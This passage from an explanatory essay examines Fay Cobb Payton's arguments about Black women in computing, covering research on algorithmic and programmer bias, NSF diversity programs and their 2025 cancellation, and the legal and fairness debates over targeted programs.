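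This happens because the software has to lower its cutoff for women so that they fill half the list, which leaves them with lower average scores than the men. Managers who judge candidates by the same criteria as the software will reject more of those women, while the lower scores matter less if managers look for other qualities. Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore recommend software that finds good candidates whom managers would otherwise miss. They call the ten-point gain from equal shortlists modest, though it is about half of what the rule could have achieved. They tested only gender, and a shortlist that is half women may not include any Black women.

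### Do more diverse teams build fairer systems?

The most direct test goes against Payton. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs that predicted people's math scores from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers training data that represented the population properly and others data with realistic gaps. Some engineers with the flawed data also got a reminder about bias, and some got the reminder plus a short guide to correcting for the gaps. The researchers then compared the programs' predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people.

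Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. The guide reduced bias for engineers who followed it, but most didn't. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs than other engineers.

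This supports a serious objection to the loop, which is that a company wanting fair software should fix its data and incentives first, whoever its programmers are. The change in OpenAI's models also supports this objection. They favored white names in 2023 but showed no racial gap in 2026. A change in who worked there is unlikely to explain such a fast shift, and Gao and colleagues suspect the cause was changes in how companies train their models.

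One finding from the experiment does support Payton's side. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. Suppose each of two programs is typically off by 10 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their predictions will typically be off by about 9.5 points, compared with about 7.7 if the correlation is 0.2. A mixed team can therefore predict more accurately than a uniform one even when no engineer is better than the others. But averaging only cancels errors that differ. If flawed data make both programs' predictions for Black women five points too low, the average will also be five points too low.

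Payton could also object that the experiment left out the decisions she cares about most. The engineers worked alone on an assigned problem with assigned data. They couldn't collect more data if they noticed that theirs left people out, or refuse to build the program. Only about 5% of them, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could provide almost no evidence about Black women as engineers.

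Some Black women have asked questions that others had missed. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-analysis software from large technology companies worked for lighter-skinned men and failed on darker-skinned women, as Dorsey (2020) recounts in *These Black Women Are Fighting For Justice In A World Of Biased Algorithms*. Buolamwini, who is Black, had already found that such software couldn't detect her own face. But she tested the software from outside the companies that built it, and any team could run the same test once she had shown how.

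A fairer test of Payton's claim would randomly vary who is on each team, let the teams choose their own data and goals, and measure how well their software works for Black women. Cowgill and colleagues ran a narrower test, and their result is a reason to doubt that hiring more Black women would make software fairer if employers changed nothing else.

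## What does Payton want done, and does it work?

Payton wants universities, companies and government agencies to change how they treat people, not just try to make Black women tougher or better prepared. In her 2020 interview with ETHW, she said organizations in all three sectors needed to reassess their climates. The abstract of her 2018 paper on Black computing faculty calls for building both supportive institutions and the resilience of Black faculty.

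### Her proposals

Some of Payton's proposals are for schools. She thinks media images put girls off computing, and to counter them she wants a deliberate effort to show young people others like themselves in the field. She also wants teachers to use coding problems from students' own communities. A class whose school buses often run late, for example, could write a program to predict when they will arrive. In her 2014 interview with NC State, Payton said such problems make computing relevant to students, and that the field also loses out when these students aren't in it. She had read about inventions that residents of a neighborhood didn't use as intended because the designers hadn't understood the neighborhood.

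For women already in the field, she stresses sponsors as well as mentors. A sponsor could argue for a Black programmer's promotion when managers meet to decide on it, but few Black women are in a position to do this. They hold 2.3% of US jobs managing computer and information systems, compared with 4.5% for Black men, according to figures cited by Fisk and colleagues. Most sponsors would therefore have to be men, or women of other races.

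Payton wants Black faculty to have a fair load of committee work. She points out that they do extra service but still hold few administrative leadership posts. She wants leaders to evaluate the culture of their departments and remove obstacles, and says that Black faculty shouldn't be visible only when a unit needs to "check a box marked 'diversity.'" In the university's summary, she doesn't suggest a limit on committee hours or a penalty for a dean whose department keeps losing people.

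She also wants diversity plans to cover race and gender together, since an employer with one target for women and another for Black staff can meet both without hiring a Black woman. Finally, she wants a shift from consuming technology to owning it and starting companies. A founder can set the climate of her own workplace, but she may depend on investors instead of an employer.

### What she did as a funder

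At the NSF, Payton started a program to expand computing research at minority-serving institutions, which include historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students. It opened in November 2020 and aimed to increase the number of NSF-funded computing projects at these institutions, according to HPCwire's *NSF Launches Minority Serving Institutions Research Expansion Program* (2020). A later call for proposals, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering Research Expansion Program*, added the goal of preparing the institutions to win grants from the agency's main computing programs.

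This fits her principle because the money changes what a college can offer instead of training individual students to cope. A Black woman at a historically Black college could join a research project there without moving to a department where she might be the only Black woman. But the program covers many kinds of institutions and isn't specifically for Black women. Counting the grants would show whether it met its goal, but not whether more Black women entered computing.

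Payton also led the NSF's funding and support for *Transforming Trajectories for Women of Color in Tech*, according to blackcomputeHER. The NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology commissioned this 2022 report, and a National Academies committee wrote it. The committee's definition of women of color includes Asian American women, who are much better represented in computing than Black women.

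Many of the recommendations by the National Academies match Payton's:

- Colleges should collect data on hiring, promotion and committee work by race and gender together, and check whether one group is doing more "invisible labor." They should also reward departments that keep women of color.
- Companies should publish workforce data by job, race and gender, and create paths to leadership for women of color.
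- Federal agencies should consider diversity plans when they award grants, and audit the institutions that receive them.
- Laws and government programs meant to widen participation should take account of how race and gender combine.

The committee also proposed measures that are less prominent in Payton's work, such as flexible hours, recruiting from community colleges, and training programs for people without computing degrees. It wanted Congress to make companies publish the demographic counts that most already file with the government.

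The committee listed two of Payton's ideas only as topics for further research: role models who don't fit the stereotype, and computing lessons that draw on students' cultures. It evidently didn't consider the evidence for either settled. The committee also named venture capital as a barrier, but none of its recommendations deals with investment in companies founded by women of color.

### Does changing the environment work?

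The most striking results come from two colleges that changed their computing departments. Fisk and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University raised women's share of its entering computer science class from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000, after changing its admissions, teaching and culture. At Harvey Mudd College, women went from 15% of computer science graduates in 2006 to 55% in 2016.

These gains are large and support Payton's view that a department can change who studies computing. Both colleges changed several things at once, so the figures don't show which change mattered most. Some of the women might otherwise have studied computing elsewhere, and the figures don't show whether Black women benefited.

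Holloway and colleagues (2014), as described by the National Academies, found a more specific barrier in engineering admissions. At the large Midwestern university they studied, applications rose 46% over five years, but admissions of women rose only 23%. The women who applied had higher grades and class ranks than the men. Addressing biases in the admissions process increased the number of women admitted, but this study didn't separate women by race either.

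Fisk and colleagues compared Black women with other students by running a separate regression for each group in their STARS survey, which covered 142 Black women, 166 Black men, 156 white women and 152 white men. Each number below is the rise in intention to stay associated with a one-point rise in the rating of a benefit, with the other 11 ratings held constant. An asterisk marks a statistically significant link.

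| Benefit of the program | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about careers | 0.22* | 0.12 | 0.24* | 0.22* |
| Working with faculty | 0.18* | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Professional networking | 0.17 | 0.30* | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Confidence in computing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25* | 0.34* |
| Working with "people like me" | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24* | 0.14 |
| Helping others see the value of computing | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.19* | 0.12 |

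Organizations that try to attract women to computing often recommend building their confidence and stressing the field's social value. Confidence and social value were both linked to staying in the field for white women but not for Black women. Fisk and colleagues conclude that many programs for "women" have mainly served white women. This supports Payton's case for treating race and gender together.

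The asterisks make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. To guard against false alarms, Fisk and colleagues multiplied each p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link) by 12, the number of benefits they tested. This correction can also hide real links, because it turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.12, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Among Black women, the link with networking (0.17) just missed the cutoff and the link with working with faculty (0.18) passed, so it would be a mistake to tell a department that only working with faculty matters to them. Fisk and colleagues call their results exploratory.

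The survey also doesn't test most of Payton's proposals. Working with a professor may involve mentoring, but it isn't the same as having a sponsor. It didn't cover committee work or whether leaders are held accountable for their department's climate. The students surveyed had already chosen computing, so the results can't show what would attract girls who haven't.

### What Black women in computing asked for

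In January 2017 Howard University hosted the first Black Women in Computing conference, with 80 participants, nearly all of them Black women. One of the questions for discussion was why interventions for women in computing don't work for Black women. Burge, Yamaguchi and Thomas (2017), in *Computing and Intersectionality*, describe the event and list six themes:

- making organizations accountable for their numbers of Black women
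- developing leaders at every stage
- more cultural and educational support
- more research on Black women
- sharing their experiences
- making their work and community more visible

Participants wanted universities and employers to be accountable for the number of Black women specifically, not just of "underrepresented minorities." One graduate student's experience at a historically Black university shows why, since all her computer science professors there were Black men. Participants also wanted better evidence on which programs work, but didn't want social scientists to treat them as "lab rats."

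In a keynote speech drawing on her research on health disparities, Payton urged Black women to look after their mental health. Several participants said this was needed, although it is advice on coping with a bad environment rather than changing it. Participants also stressed mastering the material and persisting, which again puts some of the burden on the women themselves.

The conference is good evidence of what these women wanted, but it didn't test whether any program worked. The question about interventions assumed that programs for women were failing Black women. The discussion groups also started from themes that 24 Black women had developed at a workshop the year before. About 11 of those women also attended the 2017 conference, so the agreement between the two events is less independent than it looks.

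### What has changed since January 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders directing federal agencies to end grants tied to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The NSF announced new priorities that April and began canceling grants. Woodcock (2025) reports in *Hundreds of STEM Grants Have Been Terminated* that the agency said in May it would eliminate its Division of Equity for Excellence in STEM.

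By July 8, 2025, the NSF had ended more than 1,600 projects, according to *Unraveling federal award terminations* (2026). About 5% of them, or roughly 80, belonged to the Louis Stokes Alliances for Minority Participation, groups of colleges that help minority students earn science degrees. About two-thirds of the alliances lost their grants, according to *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*.

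Black researchers led 17% of the canceled grants but only 4% of all active NSF grants, according to agency data quoted on the City University of New York blog apicciano. A grant led by a Black researcher was roughly four times as likely as the average grant to be on the canceled list. Women led 58% of the canceled grants and 34% of active ones. The data include no figure for Black women, and they don't prove that officials chose grants by the race or sex of the researcher. Black and female scientists may have been more likely to lead the projects on participation that the NSF was targeting.

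Critics of the cuts say officials also chose grants crudely. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas released a list of 3,483 NSF grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives." Slightly more than half of the grants the NSF later canceled were on it, according to Education Week (2025). The news organization ProPublica found that many grants on the list had nothing to do with DEI, and that some studies of plant biodiversity seemed to be listed because of the word "diversity."

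The change has lasted into 2026. In *Gravy Train Ends*, an opinion article that welcomes the cuts, Stepman (2026) reports that the share of NSF awards containing DEI terms is at its lowest since 2001. Some researchers may have dropped the terms but continued the work, so such research could have fallen less than that share suggests. The NSF page *Computer and Information Science and Engineering Research Expansion Program (CISE MSI)* also lists the program Payton started as "archived." It gives no reason, so the label alone doesn't show that the new policy ended the program.

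Large technology companies also cut back their diversity efforts. Meta told its staff in January 2025 that it was ending its main diversity programs, and Google dropped its hiring targets for underrepresented groups the following month.

Some researchers have challenged the grant cuts in court and have won so far. Six University of California researchers filed a class action in June 2025, and a judge ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2026 that ending grants because of their perceived viewpoints likely violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). That leaves the ruling in place but doesn't settle the question nationally. The case is ongoing and involves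 only some of the canceled grants, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026).

### Is it fair to aim programs at Black women?

The main objection is that a program reserved for one race or sex turns other people away for something they can't control. The NSF now requires that efforts to widen participation "create opportunities for all Americans" and exclude no one based on protected characteristics, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*. Researchers can still try to reach women and underrepresented groups, but their recruitment and activities must be open to everyone, as AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants* explains.

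This objection has succeeded against a program close to Payton's idea of ownership. The Fearless Fund, an investment firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that offered $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the contest likely broke a law against racial discrimination in contracts, and the fund closed it.

The objection is much weaker against most of Payton's other proposals. A fair limit on committee work would protect every professor, and a dean can investigate why people leave without favoring anyone by race. Coding problems about a neighborhood would be for the whole class. Sponsorship could be open to all employees, as long as managers checked that Black women weren't being overlooked. Payton's emphasis on environments is therefore easier to defend than a scholarship or grant that only Black women can receive.

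A program open to everyone may not help everyone equally. Fisk and colleagues' results suggest that a program built around confidence could do more to keep white students than Black women. A college could also offer career advice and more work with faculty, without excluding anyone. One person quoted in *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups* argues that better science teaching helps white men learn more too.

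Supporters of the canceled programs also say that the NSF was following the law when it funded them. In a June 2025 complaint against the agency, the legal group Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress had told the NSF to expand the participation of women and underrepresented groups. The group also said that the NSF hadn't accused researchers of breaking the terms of their grants. But a duty to widen participation doesn't settle which methods are legal, since the NSF could try to meet it through programs open to all.

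The government argues more broadly that it doesn't have to keep funding research that no longer fits its priorities. The University of California researchers reply that it can't end approved grants because it dislikes their viewpoint. Even if they win, agencies may still have considerable freedom over which new projects they fund.

In her 2014 interview with NC State, Payton argued that exclusion is a "competitive workforce issue for this country" and wastes people's talent for solving problems. Her argument gives employers and taxpayers a reason to care even if they reject her account of discrimination. If a capable programmer leaves because her manager ignores her, the employer loses her work and has to pay to replace her.

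But this argument would weaken if the country needed fewer computing workers. It also doesn't show that programs specifically for Black women are the best way to find more talent. Someone could agree with Payton about competitiveness and still prefer to spend the money on computing classes in every school that lacks them.
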